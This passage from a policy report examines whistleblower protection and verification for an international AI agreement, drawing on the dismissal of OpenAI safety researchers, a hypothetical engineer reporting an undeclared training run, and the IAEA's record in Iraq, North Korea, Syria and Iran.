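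Outside evaluators are in an even worse position. METR's staff at Anthropic work for METR, so on a plain reading they are neither employees nor contractors of Anthropic. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They represent two groups that campaign for stronger protection, but they cite good precedents. One is that Congress extended the law on reporting fraud at listed companies to the staff of subsidiaries, after officials had dismissed many cases because the employee worked for the wrong legal entity.

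Even with all these amendments, the bill would protect only reports to American recipients. No statute written for AI staff would protect a US employee who reported a lawful but dangerous project to an international body.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what information was involved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

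The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

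Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to something he passed on. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the messages, the policy in force at the time, and whatever instructions Korbak had for his work with METR, none of which is public.

The law would give the researchers little protection for the METR contacts. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the right authority, and METR is none of these. If OpenAI had authorised the contact, the researchers could say they had done as their employer asked, but that argument rests on company policy and does not give them a protected right to speak.

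Whatever the truth about the three, their former colleagues now know that someone can be dismissed after contact with an invited evaluator. The researchers said they feared that communications about their removal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A developer that wants its staff to keep talking to evaluators could publish in advance what staff may share, and let someone other than management decide disputed cases.

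### An engineer who knows of an undeclared training run

Suppose a deciding body exists and developers send it declarations, which are formal statements of what they hold and do. An inspector can check these statements. An engineer who works in San Francisco for an American developer notices a large training run that she thinks her employer left out of its declaration, and she wants to tell the body.

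| Whom she tells | Trade secrets | Export controls | If the run is classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inside the company | Little risk | Little risk | Safe only if the recipient is cleared for it |
| A US or California authority | Immunity for a confidential report of a suspected legal violation | Little risk | Safe only through an authorised official |
| The European Commission | No equivalent American immunity | Real risk if she sends technical details | Probably a crime |
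| The deciding body | No equivalent American immunity | Real risk, depending on the details and who reads them | Probably a crime |

An employee who suspects that her company left a training run out of its declaration may not be able to check, because the declaration is probably confidential. If she searches for it in files outside her own work, or copies records to prove her case, the company can punish her for breaching policy even if she has not reported anything yet. She is safer noting what she sees in the ordinary course of her job.

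Reporting inside the company carries the least legal risk. If SB 53 covers her, she can report anonymously and expect monthly updates. But someone senior must have approved a run of that size, and the report may reach that person's allies. If evaluators from a group like METR are working in the building and the company encourages staff to speak to them, she could tell them too, though they have no duty to pass it on.

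American trade-secret law gives some protection to an employee who reports to the authorities. Since 2016, a federal statute has granted immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it is sensible to consult a lawyer first. However, hiding a run from an international body would violate American law only if Congress had made it illegal. Otherwise, the employee would need some other suspected violation to report.

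The immunity covers disclosures to American officials, but not to foreign or international ones. If an employee reports to the EU or an international body, her employer could sue her for breaking her contract and disclosing trade secrets. A criminal charge is less likely but more frightening. To prove ordinary theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that she intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person who only wanted to give a warning would not have that intent. The separate offence of economic espionage covers secrets taken to benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. It defines benefit more broadly and carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. An independent international body may not count as foreign-controlled, but an employee could hardly be sure that a prosecutor would agree if some of its officials were from China.

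Whether export controls apply to an employee's report depends on what she sends. American rules cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The date, location and approximate size of a training run are unlikely to be controlled, because a foreign engineer could learn little from them about how to build a model. Training code, model weights or the design of the cluster could be controlled. Sending less reduces her legal risk, and an inspector may need only a statement that a run exists at a named site to start making inquiries.

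Classification would rule out this route altogether. If the run was for a defence or intelligence agency, its existence might be secret. Telling a foreign recipient about it would then be unlawful, however careful the employee was with the technical details. The whistleblower channels for classified information lead to American inspectors general and to Congress. The EU's Directive would not help her, because it does not affect national rules on classified information.

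If the run also looks like a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to notify the Commission of an advanced model in development, her best option under present law is to report it anonymously to the AI Office. Her only protection would be her anonymity, and the Act's confidentiality rules might stop the Commission from passing her report to the deciding body.

### Asylum, interviews and staff checks

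A treaty could remove several of these obstacles. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that countries protect people who report violations, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and give them reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. They also propose that countries let international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. They rate both ideas as highly feasible within a year, given the political will, because neither needs new technology.

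Asylum is a last resort, and it helps only someone who can leave the country. The engineer would have to give up her career and perhaps move her family, and a host country would have to accept a dispute with the US or Chinese government. Ordinary refugee law is a poor substitute because it protects people from persecution, and a government would describe her case as a prosecution for leaking. The treaty would have to name the host countries and their obligations in advance.

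Interviews would help more people, because an employee who answers an inspector's questions has not chosen to denounce anyone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how to make such meetings routine. The company would regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length would not reveal who had reported something. The arrangement is meant for places where ordinary secure messaging is not enough because a government may be watching employees by video or have tampered with their computers.

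A company could leave the best-informed people off the list. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether each visitor knows what someone in that job should know. If the company sent impostors, any of them could reveal the deception.

They also propose a solution to the engineer's first problem, that she cannot see what her employer has declared. The company would load parts of its declaration onto a computer, such as its training code and how it divides computing power among projects. She would read the parts that concern her own work while representatives of the company and the inspectors sat in the room, unable to see the screen. The inspectors would take only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that lets them confirm, without reading the code, that the company had shown her the same declaration it gave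 them. If the run was missing, or if its chips were listed under customer use, she could say so in her next private interview.

These methods depend on how many people know of a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to its Llama 3 models, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people knew of a violation and independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. If only ten people knew, the chance would fall to about 10%. The real figures would be different, because colleagues influence one another and managers would choose the ten for their loyalty. But the comparison shows why a company or state with something to hide would divide up the work. Baker and colleagues expect automation to have a similar effect, because fewer people will witness the research as AI systems do more of it.

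Financial rewards might persuade some of the remaining employees to report. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information helps collect, and it paid about $600 million in 2023. A deciding body that collected no fines would need another way to fund such rewards.

### Citizens' reporting

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every country to pass a law making it the right and the duty of its citizens to report violations to an international authority. He called this societal verification. Inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about, but a secret weapons programme would need scientists, builders and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

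Unlike asylum, Rotblat's law would let the engineer stay in her own country, which would have agreed in advance that reporting to the body was lawful. The law could override her secrecy agreement and, if its drafters were willing to go that far, the rules on trade secrets, exports and classified information as they applied to that report. A duty to report would also help her answer colleagues who called her disloyal.

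Mordechai Vanunu's case shows what can happen without such a law. Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, of which he spent about 11 in solitary confinement. Israel restricted his travel and contact with foreigners after releasing him in 2004.

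Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no treaty duty to declare the plant, and no inspectorate had a right to follow up what Vanunu said. Rotblat's law would protect people only in countries that adopted and obeyed it. A government that was breaking the treaty would have strong reason to prosecute the citizen who exposed it, so whistleblowers would still need asylum and anonymity as well as the law. An American or Chinese engineer today would be closer to Vanunu's position than to the one Rotblat imagined, although a US court would try the American in public and for a much less serious leak.

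### False reports and espionage

Any channel that protects honest reporters also largely protects dishonest ones. An employee with a grudge could invent a violation, and rewards would add a motive. A rival company or state could plant a report to trigger a costly pause. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when independent evidence confirms the allegation, which addresses false reports made for money but not those meant to harm the developer.

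The better safeguard is to treat a report as a reason to investigate, but never as enough to justify a pause. In the engineer's case, the inspectors could ask the company for the cluster's records for the dates she gave, and question other people on her team. A false claim about a large training run should be fairly easy to disprove, because a run leaves traces in chip use, electricity and staff time. It would be much harder to check what an executive said in a meeting, so the body should give such claims less weight. Investigations also burden innocent companies, so the inspectors would need to drop weak allegations quickly.

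Governments would worry more about espionage. Foreign officials who meet a developer's engineers in private could press them for secrets, or identify those with debts or grievances and recruit them later. A company could also fear that staff would leak model weights and claim to be whistleblowing.

Baker and colleagues propose narrow limits on what staff may disclose. The developer and the inspectors would agree in advance on which kinds of violation count and which questions inspectors may ask. Staff could describe a violation and say where to find the evidence, but could not transfer models, data or code except through technology that keeps the contents confidential. The developer could ask staff afterwards whether an inspector had gone beyond the agreed questions.

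That last safeguard could expose employees, because a manager who may ask what the inspector said is close to asking what the employee answered. The rule would have to let staff complain about an inspector without letting the company debrief them, perhaps by sending complaints to an official whom both sides trust. Some spying would also remain possible under the limits, since even a narrow question can reveal what a foreign government already suspects. But intelligence services recruit AI engineers without any treaty, and an inspector who works from an agreed list of questions adds less to that risk than one who can ask anything.

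## How does the IAEA learn what states do not declare?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent more than thirty years looking for nuclear work that governments left out of their declarations. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with the engineer's undeclared training run. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are known as safeguards. Most countries accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

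A state first declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the material is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts. Finally, the agency asks whether the declaration is complete, or whether the state has material and plants it has not mentioned. The agency has good methods for checking correctness but has found completeness much harder to judge.

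### From declaration to inspection

The basic contract is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities and keeps national accounts of that material, which the agency checks with its own measurements. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT have looser agreements, under which each offers a list of facilities and the agency chooses some to inspect.

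The core method is bookkeeping. For each plant or part of a plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, 0.5 kg is unaccounted for. The difference could be due to theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error, so the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy with the result. The agency's benchmark for a possible bomb is 8 kg of plutonium. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement uncertainty of 1% would be 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved anything.

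Countries with safeguards agreements, including nuclear-armed ones, send the IAEA about 700,000 accounting entries a year, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41, 2014). But a government can submit accurate accounts for one plant while secretly building another.

A state's safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of the state's peaceful nuclear material, including any it has not declared. In practice, until 1991, inspectors mostly went to agreed points in declared facilities. The agreement also limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs, and lets the state object to individual inspectors.

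### The tools for finding undeclared work

Since 1991 the agency has added new tools and tried to revive an old one, the special inspection.

| Tool | What inspectors may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Measure declared material, read accounts, use seals and cameras | Covers declared facilities |
| Additional protocol | Visit any building on a nuclear site and many related places; take samples elsewhere | The state must have accepted the protocol |
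| Environmental sampling | Find traces of past nuclear work | Inspectors must first get in, and traces can have several explanations |
| Special inspection | Seek further information or visit other locations | The agency cannot force its way in |

In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept a protocol based on it declare much more than their nuclear material. The *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), a typical example, requires Austria and twelve other EU countries to describe every building on a nuclear site, their uranium mines, their exports of specialised equipment, nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and their plans for the next ten years. They update most of this by 15 May each year. Inspectors can compare these items with one another, so a country that makes centrifuge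 parts but declares no enrichment plant and no exports would have to explain where the parts went.

The protocol also gives inspectors wider access. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working, and must state their reasons in writing. If they find an inconsistency, they may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain it. The agency may not check the expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which places to visit.

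Inspectors' access is more restricted at places the state has not listed. They may take environmental samples at any location they name, but may look around and measure radiation there only if the samples fail to settle the question. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which they send to laboratories that can analyse single microscopic particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, so a particle with 60% is evidence that somebody enriched uranium, though perhaps in another country. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult. When a result does not match a state's declaration, the agency first checks for its own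 errors, such as a mislabelled sample or contamination in the laboratory, and then raises the discrepancy with the state.

Since the 1970s, the agency has been able to request a special inspection if it considers a state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. It then seeks access to more information or other locations, in agreement with the state. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the matter "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without delay. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency has carried out one special inspection, in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of a new government that wanted to expose its predecessor. It demanded another from North Korea a year later.

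### Iraq

Iraq declared a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, with small reactors and some highly enriched fuel. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found no problems with the fuel. Meanwhile, Iraq was running several secret projects to enrich uranium, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The war over Kuwait ended this arrangement. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear programme and gave the IAEA far greater inspection powers than any safeguards agreement provides. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having a weapons programme. An Iraqi defector then told the United States about Iraq's calutrons, large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes, and US satellites photographed Iraqis moving big round objects between sites. In late June, inspectors at a military base near Fallujah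 photographed trucks leaving with the machines while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Within days, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

The agency could act in Iraq because the country had lost a war. Its inspectors seized documents, removed the highly enriched fuel and supervised the destruction of buildings. But in four years of nearly unlimited access, they did not discover that Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from the reactor fuel under safeguards. Iraq disclosed the programme after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

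The crash programme is also evidence for routine inspection. Iraq would have had to extract the uranium and build a weapon before inspectors returned and found the fuel missing. More frequent visits to declared material shorten the time available for such a plan.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the country reported about 90 grams of plutonium, about a hundredth of the agency's benchmark for a bomb. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990.

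Inspectors collected samples at North Korea's reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories dated the plutonium in them. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, and about 16 after three. All the plutonium from a single run should therefore have the same ratio. The samples had several different ratios, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. The plutonium it had shown the agency also did not match the waste.

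The agency now knew that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The waste from the earlier runs probably held the missing evidence. American satellite images showed two places near Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and workers had hidden one of them under earth and trees. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. Blix showed the satellite images to the Board, which backed him.

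On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme and let inspectors watch the freeze, but postponed their visit to the two waste sites for years, and the visit never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

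The system for checking declarations worked better in North Korea than in the other three cases. The IAEA caught a false declaration within months, mainly through its own samples. But it needed another government's satellite images to learn where to look next, and no one made North Korea open the sites.

### Syria

Syria had declared one tiny research reactor near Damascus, but it was building a much larger one at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, without telling the agency. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. The agency learned of it only after the attack, and the United States waited until April 2008 to publish its intelligence, including photographs that appeared to come from inside the building. American officials said the reactor was suited to making plutonium and that North Korea had helped to build it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general,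 criticised Israel for bombing first, and both countries for withholding the information while his inspectors could still have checked it.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had removed the wreckage and put up a new building. Samples from the site still contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said that the destroyed building was an ordinary military one and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, an explanation the agency thought improbable. Syria refused a second visit and denied access to three other places that the agency believed were connected to the site.

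Syria had no additional protocol, so the agency's remaining option was a special inspection. Some Western governments wanted it to ask for one, but it never did. North Korea had refused a special inspection in 1993, and the agency's leaders had reason to fear that a second refusal would weaken such inspections further. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

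The agency waited about 16 years for access to the three other places. In 2024 Syria, still under Bashar al-Assad, let inspectors take samples there, and at one they found many particles of processed natural uranium. The government that replaced Assad's in December 2024 has since given inspectors further access.

### Iran from Natanz to the archive

Iran had declared a research reactor in Tehran, laboratories at Isfahan and an unfinished power station at Bushehr. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the country was also building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors who visited Natanz in February 2003 found an enrichment plant with halls big enough for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

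Building the plant in secret was not clearly a violation. Under the rules Iran then followed, it had to give the agency design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the Board had adopted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report new plants as soon as they decide to build them. Iran accepted it only in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007.

The inspections that followed revealed the violations. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. It kept inspectors from taking samples there for months while it renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, but Iran said that the most highly enriched ones had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, and the agency later found this largely plausible.

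Western intelligence services supplied the next leads. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, on explosives tests and a missile warhead. In September 2009 Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. A few days later, American, British and French leaders announced that they had been watching the plant for years, so Iran probably declared it because it knew they had found out.

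In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of files and discs on Iran's past weapons work. Israel gave material from this archive to the agency. That September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named a separate warehouse at Turquzabad, which he said had held nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after Iran had emptied it, and found processed uranium. Iran let inspectors into two more sites only after another dispute and a Board resolution in 2020, and they found uranium traces at both. The agency had a legal basis for these visits because Iran was then applying its additional protocol, although it had not ratified it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

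### Inspections in Iran in late 2026

In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with the investigation into these traces. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month under a law its parliament had passed, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

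Access has varied since then. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told the Board that inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged facilities. War broke out again in February 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that the agency had no access to any declared facility from June until early September (UK government, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). Inspectors then spent 12–15 September at the Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that these were the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. No inspector has entered the bombed sites since June 2025.

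The most serious gap in the agency's knowledge concerns material that Iran had declared. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. That is enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, though Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this did not mean Iran had a bomb. Under its guidelines, the agency should verify such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By the time of that report, on 13 November, it had been unable to do so for 17 months.

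A state's declaration can contain very little information. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was stored in that complex.

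Iran says it is refusing because of safety and the threat of further attacks. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, but promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western governments reply that no state may suspend safeguards under any circumstances and that the agency sees no technical reason to stay away. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

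Iran's fear of attack is credible because its enemies have bombed the places where inspectors used to work. But a government that wanted to hide enriched uranium would cite the same fear, and the IAEA cannot tell the two motives apart from outside.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the decision to the uranium at undeclared sites, while the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives more weight to Iran's refusals since the attacks. The Western statement cites both reasons. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any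 penalty.

### How the agency checks third-party information

Several of these investigations began with what the agency calls third-party information, which can come from a government, organisation or individual other than the state under inspection. Some of it concerns trade, such as a refused order for equipment, and some comes from intelligence services. The Board learned in 1991 that the agency was using information member states had gathered by "national means", the diplomatic term for their own intelligence. Governments are not obliged to give the agency third-party information.

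Third-party information makes up a very small part of the IAEA's material, according to the agency's *Information collection and evaluation*. States themselves supply most of the material. The agency also collects scientific papers, patents and trade data, and in 2014 it had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images. These let it check some tips without help from the government that sent them.

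The 2014 report describes how IAEA staff handle a tip, such as a government's claim that another country has enriched uranium at an undeclared workshop.

1. Specialists assess whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense, and whether the activity would fall under safeguards at all. If it would not, they stop there.
2. They compare the tip with the country's declarations, the agency's past inspections, satellite pictures and other sources.
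3. If questions remain, the agency approaches the accused country first. It may write a letter asking for an explanation, or request a visit.
4. A group of staff responsible for that country weighs the reply and any samples together with everything else the agency knows about it.
5. Senior managers, a committee and a quality-control team, all within the agency's safeguards department, review the group's findings before the agency draws its annual conclusion. If there are credible signs of weapons work, the Board hears about it.

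The IAEA wrote that it does not act on any piece of information without analysing it thoroughly. Some tips have proved accurate and others not credible, though the agency did not publish a count of either. It resolves most cases after contacting the state. The agency keeps the information on a separate computer network, where only staff who need it for their work may see it.

In 2003 the agency rejected a tip from a powerful member. The United States had given it documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency's staff soon found crude errors, such as a letter from 2000 that carried the name of a minister who had left office in 1989. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks later and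 also found no such programme.

### The dispute over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Russia and Iran have long objected to what critics call "intelligence-driven" safeguards. Russia objected most strongly between 2012 and 2014, when the IAEA was extending its practice of planning inspections around all of a country's nuclear activities instead of plant by plant. Russian diplomats argued that the agency should base its conclusions on what its own inspectors had verified, and that a government making an accusation should be ready to defend it openly before the Board of Governors. They feared that the new approach would let a few countries with large intelligence services direct inspections at their rivals.

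The IAEA responded with the report GOV/2014/41 after six technical meetings with member states. In it, the agency promised that the approach would create no new rights or obligations and would use the same closed list of six objective factors for all countries. The agency based one factor, cooperation, on things it could record, such as late reports, refused visas and delays in admitting inspectors, because cooperation sounds like a matter of political judgement. It also defended the use of third-party information but gave accused states no right to see it.

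Iran has called the laptop documents forgeries and has said the same of material from Israel. It also objected that it could not answer documents it had not been allowed to keep or, in some cases, see. The agency partly agreed, reporting in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. A government may withhold copies to protect its sources, but the accused state then cannot examine the paper, stamps or file history for signs of forgery.

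The agency replies that it takes nothing at face value. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, said so in October 2018, just after Netanyahu had demanded that inspectors go to Turquzabad immediately. Amano insisted on the agency's independence, and inspectors went about four months later. Critics of the delay could point out that Iran had cleared the site in the meantime. But going at once on one government's word would have strengthened the Russian and Iranian case.

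The agency's reply is convincing when a tip leads to a place that inspectors can test. Once they had found uranium at Turquzabad, the authenticity of Israel's information mattered much less, because the agency had its own samples and Iran still had to explain them. The reply is less convincing for documents about old calculations or meetings, which leave no particles. The agency sought to corroborate the laptop documents, and for a 2011 report it drew on information from more than ten countries, its own interviews and Iran's purchases abroad. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It based that judgement on many partial sources, and a reader who distrusted most of those countries could reasonably be less confident in it.

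Corroboration also cannot correct for what governments choose to supply. Everything they supply can be true and still be mostly about their adversaries. Israel, whose own plant at Dimona is closed to inspectors, provided the archive and can decide what else to share.

Accused states also worry that what the agency learns about them will reach other governments. Under the safeguards agreement, the agency may not pass on what it learns in a country to any other government, apart from specific information that the Board needs. According to Associated Press, Iran complained in November 2026 about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep its own work confidential. Associated Press learned of that request from a confidential report to member states, which it and Reuters both saw on the day the agency circulated it. Such reports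 are summaries, so the leak does not show that detailed inspection records leak too, but Iran can cite it as a reason for telling the agency less.

### Where the discoveries began

Most of the major discoveries in the four countries began outside ordinary inspection.

| Discovery | Source of the first strong lead | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme, 1991 | A defector and US satellites | Photographs, documents, an inventory |
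| Iraq's crash programme, 1995 | A defection | Checks on the documents that Iraq released |
| North Korea's extra plutonium, 1992 | The agency's own samples | The discovery itself |
| North Korea's waste sites, 1992–93 | US satellites | A demand for access, which failed |
| Iran's plant at Natanz, 2002 | An exile group | Its size, and evidence of earlier violations |
| Syria's reactor, 2007–08 | Israeli and US intelligence | Uranium particles |
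| Iran's plant at Fordow, 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's late declaration | Checks on the design |
| Iran's warehouse at Turquzabad, 2018 | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles |

Seven of the eight leads came from outside the agency's inspections, though the share depends on how one divides the cases. Counting only the first discovery in each country gives three out of four. Two other countries are not in these counts. British and American intelligence exposed Libya's centrifuge programme in 2003. South Korea itself admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, soon after its additional protocol came into force and required a fuller declaration.

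The one-eighth share in these figures understates what inspectors contributed. Without their samples, the case would have rested on photographs from two hostile governments, against Syria's claim that the building was an ordinary military one. The table also leaves out cheating that inspections deterred. A government that expects inspectors to count its declared uranium every month has to mine, enrich and store a second supply in secret, which costs more and is harder to conceal.

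The cases also don't show how much inspectors and intelligence services have both missed. They do show that a tip reaches the agency when it suits the person or government that has it. Israel told the agency about Turquzabad months after taking the archive, and about the reactor at Dair Alzour only after destroying it.

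## Could an AI body rely on declarations and intelligence in the same way?

IAEA inspectors can test a tip about a hidden enrichment plant by sampling the building for uranium. An AI inspectorate could similarly test a tip about a hidden data centre by visiting the site, because a hall full of chips is easy to recognise from inside. It would have no comparable test for a tip about an algorithm or a safety result, and a decision to pause could easily depend on one of those.

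### Counting uranium and counting models

| Question | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| How much is dangerous? | About 8 kg of plutonium | Nobody knows how much computing power |
| What remains after the work? | Particles that last for years | Mostly logs, which the developer controls |
| Who has the facts? | The state, or companies it licenses | Private companies |
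| What must a cheat build first? | Usually a plant | Perhaps nothing, if it already has the chips |

Nuclear bookkeeping works because removing plutonium reduces the measured stock. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's accounts still balance after a theft. IFP writes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. A developer could therefore declare every copy it knows of and still be wrong about how many exist. Algorithms are even harder to account for, because an engineer can simply remember one.

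Governments also know less about AI than about nuclear material. The United States keeps no national accounts of training runs like those kept for nuclear material. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to collect information privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it, according to IFP. IFP also says that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

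A declaration from the US government would therefore mostly repeat what companies had told officials. North Korea's false plutonium figures were evidence against its government, but if a US declaration left out a training run, the government might have lied, or the company might have lied to the government. If it left out an incident, the company might not have known about it, as OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for weeks.

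Some American proposals would give the government more information to declare. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP also proposes placing staff from CAISI, the US testing centre, inside the companies.

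Even a well-informed government may not be the right one to ask about a training run. The White House has asserted that the company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when IFP wrote, on advanced American chips in Thailand that it rented through a cloud service. China could have declared every data centre on its territory without mentioning that run, and Thailand could have declared the data centre that housed the chips without knowing what the customer was doing there. An inspectorate would need the cloud company's customer records as well as both declarations.

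### A draft treaty built on chips

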